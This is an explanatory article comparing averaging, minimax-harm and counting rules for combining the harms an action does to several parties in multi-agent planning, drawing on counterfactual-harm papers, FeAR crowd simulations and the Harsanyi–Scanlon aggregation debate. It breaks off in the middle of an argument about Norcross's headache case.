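# Combining harms to several parties into one choice: averaging, protecting the worst-off and counting in multi-agent planning

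## What does a planner have to combine when one action affects several parties?

When a planning agent shares its surroundings with others, each action it can take will usually leave some of them better off and some worse off. A warehouse robot that parks in an aisle may block one worker and clear the way for another. The robot can take only one action at a time, so it needs a way to combine the effects on different parties into a single ranking of its actions. Economists and moral philosophers have long argued over how a government or a person should do this. AI researchers face the same problem when they write the objective for a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software.

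The acting agent is the one that chooses the action, and an affected party is any other agent or person whose situation the action changes. For an action a and a party i, the harm score hᵢ(a) measures how much worse off the action leaves that party compared with a baseline action or outcome. A positive score is a harm and a negative score is a benefit. An action that affects five parties therefore has five harm scores. An aggregation rule is a function that combines these scores into one number, and the acting agent chooses the action for which that number is best.

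Three rules are simple enough to write in a line each, for n parties:

- Mean rule: choose the action with the lowest (h₁(a) + … + hₙ(a)) / n.
- Minimax-harm rule: choose the action with the lowest maxᵢ hᵢ(a), the largest single score on its list.
- Count rule: choose the action with the fewest parties for whom hᵢ(a) > 0. Variants maximise the number of parties with hᵢ(a) < 0, or minimise the harmed minus the helped.

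Suppose action A has the scores (0.6, 0.1, −0.3, −0.4, −0.4). It harms two parties and helps three, and its largest single harm is 0.6. Its mean is −0.08, a slight benefit overall, but the mean is negative only because of netting, which lets one party's benefit cancel another party's harm. If the three benefits counted as zero, the mean would be 0.14.

The acting agent usually also has its own goal. It can weigh the aggregate harm against that goal, or use the harm scores to remove actions from the feasible set before pursuing the goal.

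### Where the scores come from

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards, and a value function V(s) gives the total reward, or return, that an agent can expect from state s onwards. A natural measure of harm to an agent is therefore the loss in its expected return. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) built an acting agent that considers the value functions of whoever may act after it. The simplest baseline they use is the initial state. For example, if another agent's expected return is 10 at the start and falls to 7 after the acting agent takes the only key to a workshop, the harm is 3.

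Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' formula for avoiding harm credits the acting agent with min(V(s′), V(s₀)) for each value function, where s₀ is the initial state and s′ is the state in which it stops. The agent loses reward if the value falls below its starting level but gains nothing if it rises above that level. When each value function belongs to a different party, one party's gain therefore can't offset another's loss. Gains and losses to the same party can still offset each other, and they point out that the best policy may do damage and then just enough good to make up for it.

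They also give formulas without that ceiling. One adds up the other agents' expected returns, each multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that sets how much the acting agent cares about that agent. Another uses only the lowest of these weighted returns. With equal coefficients, this is the maximin-welfare rule, which leaves the worst-off party at the highest possible level. It is easy to confuse with the minimax-harm rule. Say one party starts at 10 and another at 3. The first action takes them to 6 and 2, the second to 9 and 1. The largest loss is 4 under the first action and 2 under the second, so the minimax-harm rule selects the second. The worst-off party ends at 2 under the first action and 1 under the second, so the maximin-welfare rule selects the first.

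Harm can also be a loss of ability. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) counts the goals that other agents could reach before the acting agent's plan but not after it. In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and contaminates every cell it touches with oil, which animals cannot cross. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, all three goals become unreachable and the plan scores 3. The truck can also clean up to three cells, and a plan that includes cleaning leaves only the wood unreachable, for a score of 1.

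Klassen and colleagues' second score counts the particular plans that no longer work. The cleaner route gets 2, because the raccoon can still reach the fountain but has to find another way there. So the same route harms one animal if harm means a lost goal, but both animals if harm means a plan that no longer works.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses the same two-stage structure. It first scores each human's individual power, then needs a rule for combining the scores across people, time and possible futures. These scores measure a level of power, so a planner would still have to subtract a baseline to get a harm score.

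### Default action or default utility

The most developed accounts of harm to an individual are counterfactual, meaning they compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. In these accounts, utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. The accounts differ over what "otherwise" should mean.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare with a default action, such as giving no treatment. Their harm is the expected value of

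max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the action taken),

and they work it out case by case, holding fixed everything about the person that the action does not influence. Benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between two actions if one has more harm and, by the same amount, more benefit. To break the indifference they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. In a dose-response model for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the treatment effect.

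Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare with a default utility d, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below d and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, then give the harm a size:

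max(0, min(d, utility of the better outcome) − utility of the actual outcome),

where they take the largest value over all the alternatives that pass the causal test. The min keeps the formula from demanding the impossible. On a $100 restaurant bill, with utility equal to the tip divided by 100 and a customary tip of 20%, d is 0.2. A customer with only $5 in cash who leaves all of it does the waiter no harm. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

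Any case that passes the plain test of whether things would have gone differently also passes the causal test, as do some cases that fail the plain one. Beckers and colleagues describe a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so the plain test finds that the heart attack did him no harm. Their definition of actual causation finds harm, because it lets us imagine away the heart attack while holding some facts fixed, such as that the cannonball did not kill him. Richens and colleagues can get such verdicts by measuring harm along selected causal paths only, but Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives modellers too much freedom to get the answer they want. Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which a soldier is drowning in a river. If his officer swims out, one sniper shoots the soldier;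 if the officer stays put, another does. The soldier dies either way, yet the actual-causation account holds that the officer harmed him by staying put.

### Two treatments, two sets of scores

Both camps analyse the same medical example. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

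To go further, we need to know what would have happened to each patient under the other options, and we can't work that out from survival rates alone. Richens and colleagues model patients with three independent traits. Half of all patients are robust and recover unaided, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are fatally allergic to Treatment 2. We can count 100 such patients as 100 affected parties.

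If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies on it would have died untreated. Treatment 2 kills 20 people. Half of them were robust and would have lived without treatment, so it harms 10.

Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative. All 20 deaths under Treatment 2 count as harm because the drug caused them, regardless of what the disease would have done later. Treatment 1 also leaves 20 dead, but it harms only the 16 who would have survived on Treatment 2.

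| Per 100 patients | Deaths | Harmed, against no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | Harmed, against being cured (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Both accounts favour Treatment 1, but for rather different reasons. In the model, four patients in the hundred have the worst of all three traits and die whatever anyone does. The drug kills them under Treatment 2, and the disease kills them under Treatment 1. If Beckers and colleagues kept their comparison with every alternative but dropped actual causation, they would no longer count those four as harmed by Treatment 2. Its count would fall from 20 to 16, the same as Treatment 1's.

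The baseline can also determine whether an aggregation rule distinguishes between two treatments. If each death that counts as harm scores 1, the largest single harm relative to no treatment is 0 for Treatment 1 and 1 for Treatment 2, so the minimax-harm rule ranks Treatment 1 above Treatment 2. Relative to being cured, the largest single harm is 1 for both, so the rule ranks them equally.

Beckers and colleagues think no treatment is a bad default because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody, so someone who only wanted to minimise harm would withhold Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues weigh harm against benefit, so the objection applies to them only if their harm aversion, λ, is large enough. With survival worth 1, giving Treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and giving nothing is worth 0.5, so withholding is better once λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues tried values of 10 and 100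 in the aripiprazole model and called a relatively large λ appropriate for medicine. The objection therefore seems to apply, because at those values their planner would withhold Treatment 2 if it were the only drug available, even though it raises survival from 50% to 80%.

Their defence is that the default action is part of the question and can change with it. If clinical guidelines require Treatment 1 and the doctor does nothing, the right comparison is with Treatment 1, and on the same model doing nothing harms 30 patients in 100. They add that in medicine, a drug's harms are ordinarily stated relative to a placebo. Few people would call a drug harmful just because it works less well than its rival for some patients.

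### Choosing the baseline

Someone also has to choose the default utility. Beckers and colleagues accept this and consider it an advantage. On their view, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a European country where he can't. A causal model doesn't determine either kind of baseline, and reasonable people will choose different ones.

Some papers use other baselines. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the expected harm of a decision against a baseline decision that actually produced the harmless outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with one that does worse on average, to find the individuals who do worse under the better action.

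Changing the baseline can turn a harm into a benefit. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, is injured. Suppose his utility is 0.5 after hitting the fence, 0 after hitting the car and 1 if unhurt. The swerve then has a harm score of 0.5 if the baseline is Bob being unhurt, but −0.5 if the baseline is doing nothing and hitting the car.

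Harm and benefit can also have separate thresholds. Beckers and colleagues replace the single default with an interval from d_h to d_b. Utility below d_h is a harm, utility above d_b is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. If guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a present costing $15 to $20, a $12 present harms the child, a $40 one benefits the child, and a $16 one does neither. An aggregation rule that uses only harm scores therefore cannot account for losses within the interval. If an action moves a thousand children from $20 presents to $15 presents, its harm score is zero for every one of them. Standard cost-benefit analysis sets d_h equal to d_b, so it has no such interval.

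### What each rule needs to know

The mean rule is meaningful only if harms are measured in comparable units, so that 0.1 is the same amount of harm for every party. Suppose the first party's harm in action A was recorded as 0.6 on a scale with units twice as large as everyone else's, and should have been 1.2. Correcting it moves the mean from −0.08 to 0.04, which turns an overall benefit into an overall harm. Beckers and colleagues state this assumption when they discuss summing harms, and then add a penalty for harm that falls disproportionately on an identifiable group.

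Welfare economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparability. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) sets out the classic contrast between two rules. The economist John Harsanyi's sum of utilities needs cardinal utilities that are comparable between people, so that the sizes of gains and losses are meaningful. The philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle needs only ordinal ones, which are enough to rank who is worse off than whom. The minimax-harm rule's requirements fall between these. It never adds harms, so it doesn't need a common unit for adding them, but it does need to compare the sizes of different parties' losses, which can't be done from a ranking of who is worst off.

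The count rule needs only the sign of each score, not its size. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines separate measures for the proportion of individuals harmed (the "harm rate") and the expected size of the loss (the "harm value"). A planner that has only the harm rate can count how many parties are harmed but can't average their losses.

When information is poor, the count rule is the safest as far as units are concerned, but it is sensitive to the choice of baseline. Moving Bob's baseline from doing nothing to being unhurt adds 1 to his score for every action the car could take, so the swerve goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and staying on course goes from 0 to 1. Every action's mean rises by the same amount, so the mean rule ranks the actions as before. The count of harmed parties rises by one for both actions, but it would not rise for a third action that left Bob unhurt. The mean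 rule's ranking is unaffected by the baseline only when the rule nets negative scores against positive ones. If the planner sets negative scores to zero before averaging, the swerve and the collision both score 0 for Bob against doing nothing, and the mean no longer reflects that the swerve spared him the worse injury.

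## How different are the actions that the rules select?

Suppose the acting agent can take action A, whose harm scores appear above, or one of three others. The table gives each action's scores for the same five parties, followed by the numbers the rules use. Bold marks the best entry in each column.

| Action | Harm scores | Mean | Largest harm | Parties harmed | Parties helped | Harmed minus helped | Lowest score |
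|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.1, −0.3, −0.4, −0.4 | **−0.08** | 0.6 | 2 | **3** | **−1** | −0.4 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.1** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.18 | 0.9 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | **−0.9** |

The mean rule selects A, the minimax-harm rule selects B, and the rule that minimizes the number of parties harmed selects C. Only the rule that seeks the greatest benefit to any one party selects D. The other two counting rules, maximizing the number helped and minimizing the number harmed minus the number helped, also select A. A planner's instructions must therefore specify what to count, because counting the harmed and counting the helped lead to different actions here.

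The rules also rank different actions last. C harms only one party, but that party loses 0.9, which puts C last on both the mean and the largest harm. B comes last on the number of parties harmed, because that rule counts a harm of 0.1 the same as a harm of 0.9. If benefits count as zero instead of offsetting harms, the four means become 0.14, 0.1, 0.18 and 0.3, and the mean rule selects B instead of A.

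These artificial numbers show that the rules can select different actions from the same set, but not how often they do. Adding one action can make some of the rules agree. Suppose action E leaves all five parties exactly at the baseline, so each scores zero. E's largest harm is 0 and it harms nobody, so the minimax-harm rule and the fewest-harmed rule now both select it. The mean rule still selects A, because −0.08 is lower than 0, and D still offers the greatest single benefit. If the baseline is an action that the acting agent could actually take, an action like E is always available.

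### A harm score for lost room to move

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) compares several aggregation rules in a simulated crossing. It uses a score called feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), which measures how much one agent's movement reduces the movements open to another. The same four researchers, at Delft University of Technology, first proposed FeAR for a grid world in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023), and the later version handles continuous motion.

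An action here is an acceleration, with a size and a direction, that an agent keeps up for a short window of time. It is feasible for agent j if it doesn't lead j into a collision with an obstacle or another agent, given what everyone else is doing. To measure how much choice j has, George and colleagues divide the range of possible accelerations into cells, simulate the paths in each cell, throw out any cell that contains a collision, and add up the areas of the cells that remain. They do this once with agent i's actual action aᵢ and once with its expected move μᵢ. If Vⱼ is the total area in each case, then

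FeARᵢⱼ = (Vⱼ(μᵢ) − Vⱼ(aᵢ)) / (Vⱼ(μᵢ) + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They then clip the result to lie between −1 and 1.

The baseline is the expected move, called the *move de rigueur*, which is what the norms of the situation call for. It can be as simple as carrying on at the same speed in the same direction. An agent with a positive score is being "assertive" towards the other agent, and one with a negative score is being "courteous". In the paper's first example, a robot makes a U-turn across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down to let it through. The robot scores 0.3 because it leaves the pedestrian with 30% less room to act than if it had carried on as before. The pedestrian scores −0.1 because slowing down gives the robot 10% more room.

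Clipping changes the scores of large benefits but not of harms. An agent can't lose more than all of its options, so the unclipped score never exceeds 1. It falls below −1 whenever an action more than doubles the other agent's options. A move that gives a boxed-in pedestrian ten times as many options therefore gets −1, the same as a move that doubles them. A mean of clipped scores understates large benefits, and a planner looking for the greatest single benefit can't tell the two moves apart.

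### Agent 3 at the crossing

The crossing has eight agents. Agents 3, 4, 5 and 6 meet in the middle, where 3 has to make way for 6, 6 for 5, 5 for 4, and 4 for 3. If they are all too cautious, they gridlock. Agents 1 and 2 travel alongside agent 3, while agents 7 and 8 come towards it one behind the other. The expected moves come from a standard model of pedestrians in which people steer away from one another. If all eight agents made those moves, none would collide.

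George and colleagues first scored a given set of actions after the fact. All four central agents were accelerating across somebody's path, but each took room from one neighbour and gave room to another. Agent 4, for example, was assertive towards 5 and courteous towards 3, and this chain of courtesies helped prevent the gridlock. Sensible behaviour in traffic can therefore harm some agents and benefit others.

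They then let agent 3 choose. It tried a grid of accelerations of different sizes and directions, and for each one it calculated its FeAR score on each of the other seven agents. Most accelerations were courteous to some agents and assertive to others, so agent 3 needed an aggregation rule. George and colleagues compared these:

- the lowest mean score;
- the lowest maximum score, which is the minimax-harm rule;
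- the lowest minimum score, which gives the greatest courtesy to any one agent;
- the number of agents towards whom agent 3 is courteous or assertive.

George and colleagues conclude that the choice of aggregation method can lead to "vastly different" actions. They show the chosen accelerations as dots on heat maps but don't give a figure for how far apart the dots are. The study is therefore good evidence that the rules can disagree when the scores come from a simulation and weren't picked to make a point, but much weaker evidence of how much they disagree.

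This comparison also covers only one scenario, with one agent choosing. Agent 3 predicts the other seven agents' actions perfectly, because its predictions are the actions from the earlier analysis. A real robot would need a prediction model, and errors in its predictions would affect every score. George and colleagues don't compare how the eight agents fare under the different rules, so the study doesn't show which rule led to fewer delays or near misses. They say the method takes too much computation for real-time use.

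The second rule is called Rawlsian because it protects the agent that comes off worst. But FeAR measures loss relative to the expected move, so the rule protects the agent that loses the largest share of its options, which may not be the agent left with the fewest.

The expected move also limits which actions the minimax-harm rule can select. By definition, an agent that makes its expected move scores zero on everyone, as action E does. Suppose the expected move is on agent 3's grid and doesn't cause a collision, given what the others are actually doing. Then neither the minimax-harm rule nor the fewest-harmed rule can select an action that is assertive towards anybody, because the expected move would score better. The mean rule still can, if the room that some agents gain outweighs the room that others lose. When the mean and minimax-harm rules select different actions under these conditions,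 they differ on whether agent 3 may take room from one agent to give more to another.

The number of agents harmed depends on the baseline, as it did in Bob's case. In another example, agent 1 meets agents 2 and 3 head-on and slows down. If everyone is supposed to hold their course, slowing down is courteous to both and harms neither. If everyone is supposed to swerve left, slowing down is still courteous to agent 2 but assertive towards agent 3, so one agent is harmed.

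### What the score picks up and what it misses

FeAR measures lost options, whether or not the other agent wanted to use them. Two agents who accelerate past each other on paths that never cross get scores of 0.2 and 0.1, because each rules out some accelerations for the other. An action with a small score can still cause a crash. George and colleagues describe an agent caught between one agent coming up behind and another cutting across in front. The agent in the middle hits the one behind if it brakes and the one in front if it accelerates hard. They call accelerating the socially better choice, because it is courteous to the agent behind and only slightly assertive towards the one in front. The score towards the agent in front can be small despite the crash because most of that agent's other accelerations would have avoided it. A planner that uses FeAR therefore needs a separate rule against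 collisions, like the one in agent 3's search.

Whichever rule the planner uses, the aggregate also depends on which options the other agent has already lost, because the fraction in the formula is the share of that agent's remaining options that an action takes away. If a pedestrian has 100 possible moves and a robot blocks 10 of them, the robot's score is 0.1. If a wall already rules out 80 of the other moves, the robot blocks 10 of the remaining 20, and its score rises to 0.5. If the wall instead rules out exactly the 10 moves that the robot would have blocked, the robot takes nothing further away and its score is 0.

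The first change makes the same restriction count for more when it falls on a party with few options left. George and colleagues found that the scores rose when they added corridor walls to one of their cases and lane boundaries to another. They think this matches intuition. If a planner must take 10 moves from either an agent with 100 or an agent with 20, the scores are 0.1 and 0.5. Under both the mean rule and the minimax-harm rule, the planner will take the moves from the agent with 100, so even a planner that only averages the scores gives some protection to the worse-off. The fewest-harmed rule does not provide this protection, because either choice counts as one party harmed.

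The second change is more troublesome when another agent replaces the wall. In one of George and colleagues' cases, agents 1 and 3 both accelerate towards agent 2, who is standing still between them and cannot avoid a collision. Yet agents 1 and 3 each score zero on agent 2, because if either had stayed put, the other would still have hit agent 2. The mean, the maximum and the count are all calculated from those zeros, so no choice of aggregation rule can recover the omitted harm.

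For a planner acting alone, zero may well be the right number. If agent 3 is going to hit agent 2 whatever happens, agent 1 can't save agent 2 by holding back. This reasoning fails if agent 1's prediction is wrong, or if agent 3 is reasoning in the same way. In the second case, each agent expects the other to keep advancing and judges its own advance harmless, so together they cause a collision that neither has counted. The rule against collisions would stop both agents in this extreme case, since each would be in the crash itself. It wouldn't help if two agents removed the same options from a third agent without touching anyone.

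George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, address this by scoring groups. They replace the actions of all the members of a group with their expected moves at the same time, then measure how much room the affected agent gets back. In their main example, a robot in a grid world cuts across the paths of seven pedestrians and runs into four of them. By its individual scores, the robot is assertive towards only three pedestrians, and two of the four it hits are not among them. The group scores show that it plays a part in restricting all seven. A planner that counts the parties it harms would therefore count three using individual scores and seven using group scores.

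They also ran 250 cases in each of three scenarios with eight agents. Group effects were generally strongest where everyone crossed aggressively, and weakened as the other agents got further away. Individual scores are therefore least reliable in dense, aggressive crowds, where they would probably be most useful to a planner. Checking every possible group among k agents takes about 2ᵏ simulated alternatives, so the work grows quickly as agents are added. Their algorithm avoids some of this work by dropping the courteous agents and testing small groups before large ones.

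The group score combines several agents' effects on one party, so the acting agent still needs an aggregation rule to combine its own effects on several parties. The 2026 paper does not return to that comparison.

### Where to leave the doll

The chosen actions are easier to see in an older example, one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' gridworlds. Several agents enter at different points, and each agent's goal is to play with a doll and then leave it somewhere for the next. Each agent receives a reward of −1 per step. The acting agent goes first and decides where to leave the doll.

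Its reward at each step is α₁ · r₁, where r₁ is its own reward and α₁ is the weight it gives to itself. When it finishes, in state s′, it also receives γ · α₂ · F(s′). Here γ is the discount factor for future rewards and α₂ is the caring coefficient. F takes one of three forms, in which V and s₀ mean the same as before and P(V) is the probability attached to each value function:

- Expected return: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)
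- Worst case: F(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0
- Losses only: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, the doll ends up in a different place under each of the three forms. The agent that maximises expected return puts it close to most of the other agents. The worst-case agent puts it where the agent furthest away has the shortest possible walk. The agent that considers only losses leaves it where it found it, because moving it would make agent 6 worse off.

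A one-dimensional version shows why. Five later agents are at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 along a corridor, and the doll is at position 9. We ignore the effort of carrying it. All five agents are equally likely to matter, so P(V) is the same for each.

| Doll left at | Total walk for all five | Longest walk | Largest increase for any agent | Agents worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **12** | 8 | 7 | 1 |
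| 5 | 19 | **5** | 4 | 1 |
| 9 (where it started) | 31 | 9 | **0** | **0** |

Position 2 is the median of the five positions, and the median always minimises total distance. Position 5 is halfway between the two agents at the ends. The losses-only agent stays at 9 because any move would lengthen somebody's walk, and its rule does not count the walks that become shorter.

The last two columns show what rules other than Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' formulas would do. With the initial state as the baseline, the minimax-harm and fewest-harmed rules would both leave the doll at 9. The maximin-welfare rule, which is what the worst-case formula amounts to here, would move it to 5. Minimax harm and maximin welfare are both meant to protect the worst-off, yet they select different actions. Leaving the doll at 9 spares the agent at 10 a longer walk, but the agent at 0 still has to walk nine steps,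 the longest walk of any agent.

All three formulas give their final reward only when the acting agent finishes, so if that reward would be negative, the agent may do better never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected-return formula if every step has a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted and the agent has a way to guarantee that it finishes. In the doll example, every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting.

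The weights can change the action as much as the rule does. In another of their gridworlds, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden that belongs to agent 2, who loses 20 if anyone walks through it. Agent 1 adds up everyone's expected returns, giving itself and agent 3 a weight of 1 each. It walks through the garden if agent 2's weight is 0, and goes the long way round if that weight is 1. If the weight is 10, agent 1 gives up 50 to build a fence, and agent 3 has to go the long way round too. Agent 1 builds the fence because, at that weight, it counts someone walking through the garden as a loss of 200 instead of 20.

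## What does averaging permit, and what is the case for it?

The mean rule selects action A, whose benefits total 1.1 and whose harms total 0.7. The rule sets no limit on what a single party can lose. If the first party's score rose from 0.6 to 0.99, A's mean would be just below zero, and the rule would still choose A over action E, which leaves everyone at the baseline.

When benefits count as zero, the rule switches to B. A planner can also count benefits partially, multiplying each by a weight w between 0 and 1 before adding. A's total is then 0.7 − 1.1w, while B's is 0.5 and E's is 0. A beats B when w is above about 0.18, and beats E when w is above about 0.64.

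Richens and colleagues' harm aversion, λ, works the same way. Subtracting an extra λ times the harm makes each unit of harm count 1 + λ times, which gives the same ranking as multiplying benefits by 1/(1 + λ). A planner with λ above about 0.57 would therefore choose E over A. At a λ of 10, one of the values they tried, an action beats doing nothing only if its benefits total more than eleven times its harms.

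Few people object to offsetting a harm with a benefit when both go to the same person. Someone who gets a sore arm from a vaccination, for example, also gets the protection. In action A, however, the party who loses 0.6 gets nothing in return.

### When the mean and the sum differ

For a fixed list of n parties, the mean is the sum divided by n, so both give the same ranking of actions. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, makes an exception for population policy, where the number of people depends on the choice. If ten people each have a welfare of 8 and an eleventh is added with a welfare of 5, the sum rises from 80 to 85 but the mean falls from 8 to about 7.7.

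A planner can run into the same trouble without creating anybody. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a quiet aisle, where it would delay two workers by 0.3 each, or a busy one, where it would delay ten others by 0.1 each. If it averages over only the workers it meets, the busy aisle looks better, at 0.1 against 0.3, but the sum favours the quiet aisle, at 0.6 against 1. The remedy is to average over all twelve workers for both routes, counting zero for anyone the robot doesn't meet. The means are then 0.05 for the quiet aisle and about 0.08 for the busy one, so the average also favours the quiet aisle.

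Averaging only over the parties that an action harms is worse still, because a planner that minimises this average can improve its score by slightly harming bystanders. If two parties each lose 0.6, the average is 0.6. If the action also takes 0.1 from each of three other parties, the average drops to 0.3, although nobody has gained and the total harm has risen from 1.2 to 1.5. Action C, which takes 0.9 from one party, has an average of 0.9. If it also took 0.1 from each of the other four, its average would be 0.26, lower than A's 0.35.

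### Harsanyi's two arguments

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave two arguments for adding utilities. One is a theorem about how a group's ranking must relate to the rankings of its members. It has three premises:

- Each party ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability.
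- The group's ranking also goes by expected utility.
- If every party is indifferent between two prospects, the group's ranking treats them as equally good.

It follows that the group ranks options by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. To get an unweighted sum, we must also assume that swapping two people's positions makes no difference and that everyone's utility is in the same units.

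An example shows why these premises lead to a weighted sum. Suppose one outcome gives two parties utilities of (1, 0), another gives them (0, 1), and a third gives them (0.5, 0.5). A fair coin toss between the first two gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, so each is indifferent between the toss and (0.5, 0.5). The group must then rank the toss and (0.5, 0.5) equally. The group also goes by expected utility, so the toss is worth exactly halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Therefore (0.5, 0.5) must have that same value, with nothing added for being equal. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum of the parties' utilities is consistent with all of the results.

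The same case shows which premises critics reject. Someone who cares about equal outcomes has to reject the premise about indifference, because they will prefer (0.5, 0.5) to the toss, which always leaves one party with nothing. Someone who cares about equal chances will think a toss is fairer than giving the 1 to the first party. They have to reject expected utility for the group, since a toss between two equally good outcomes can't have a higher expected utility than either. Governments sometimes act as though equal chances matter. *What is the general Welfare?* lists draft lotteries, calls for jury service and random tax audits as policies that treat people equally beforehand but not afterwards.

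Other critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the utilities measure anything worth adding. The theorem's utilities come from choices between gambles. If a woman is indifferent between a certain $30 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, $30 gets a utility halfway between those of $0 and $100. The first $30 may do her as much good as the next $70, or she may just dislike gambling. Harsanyi reports that John Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow both objected that such numbers merely express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance.

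The theorem also supports netting. With a fixed baseline, each harm score is the party's baseline utility minus its utility under the action, so the action with the lowest sum of harm scores has the highest sum of utilities. This no longer holds if the planner sets negative scores to zero, so the theorem supports the version of averaging that selects A.

In his other argument, Harsanyi asks what a self-interested person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the four-action example, the chooser has a one-in-five chance of being each party, so their expected harm from A is its mean, −0.08. A chooser who minimises expected harm will therefore follow the mean rule. The chooser would have to imagine having each person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. Harsanyi accepts that we know little about how tastes produce utility and will make significant mistakes,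 especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he doesn't think this makes comparisons between people meaningless.

Rawls replied that people who didn't know their odds would guard against the worst position. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, quotes a different reply from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in 1982. He argued that people could reasonably object to a principle even if a self-interested chooser with an equal chance of being anyone would pick it. Those it left worst off would have a reasonable complaint if their situation was extremely bad and some alternative left nobody nearly as badly off.

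### Putting everyone in the same units

Using the wrong unit for one party can change which action wins. The table extends the earlier correction from action A to all four actions by doubling the first party's score for each.

| Action | Mean with the original scores | Mean with the first party's scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| A | **−0.08** | 0.04 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.12 | **−0.06** |

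The mean rule now selects D, which helps the first party and harms the other four. It switches to D once the multiplier exceeds 5/3. The minimax-harm rule still selects B, because B's largest harm exceeds D's only when the multiplier is above 5.

A planner can't learn the right scale for each party's harms just by watching what the parties do. In the doll example, each agent loses 1 for every step it takes. An agent that lost 2 per step, with nothing else in its reward, would take the same route, but its harms would count twice as much in the sum. Whoever builds the planner has to choose the scale or find other evidence for it.

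Arrow wrote in 1951 that adding one person's utility to another's seems to make no sense. Yet *What is the general Welfare?* observes that economists still commonly assume utilities are comparable and add them up. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparison and draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who suggested using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Harsanyi appeals to everyday life. If you have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, you'll probably think about which of your friends would enjoy it most. That seems right, but picking the keenest friend takes only a rough comparison. Applying the table's mean rule requires knowing whether a multiplier is 1.5 or 2.

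### A football match and a headache

Even if harms could be measured perfectly on a common scale, adding them would let many small harms outweigh one grave harm. In Scanlon's best-known case against adding, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without taking a World Cup match off the air for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour to run, and his injury won't get worse in that time. If the hour of shocks is a million times as bad as one viewer missing fifteen minutes of football, adding the harms favours leaving Jones there when more than a million people are watching.

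Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Only the reasons of individuals count, so we can't add the viewers' complaints together. Jones's complaint is far stronger than any one viewer's.

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the case and doubts, half jokingly, that most people would share the verdict. A reader raises a more serious objection in the comments, that we would be rescuing Jones from a harm while the viewers would only miss a benefit. If that is right, a planner that adds up harms but sets benefits to zero would rescue Jones too, and the case is stronger evidence against netting benefits against harms than against adding up harms. To test adding alone, we need a case with small harms on the other side.

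Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, uses headaches. A vast number of people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. If a headache has any positive harm score and a death has a finite one, then enough headaches add up to more than the death. Norcross argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, should accept this even if they don't start out by adding scores. He builds a chain:

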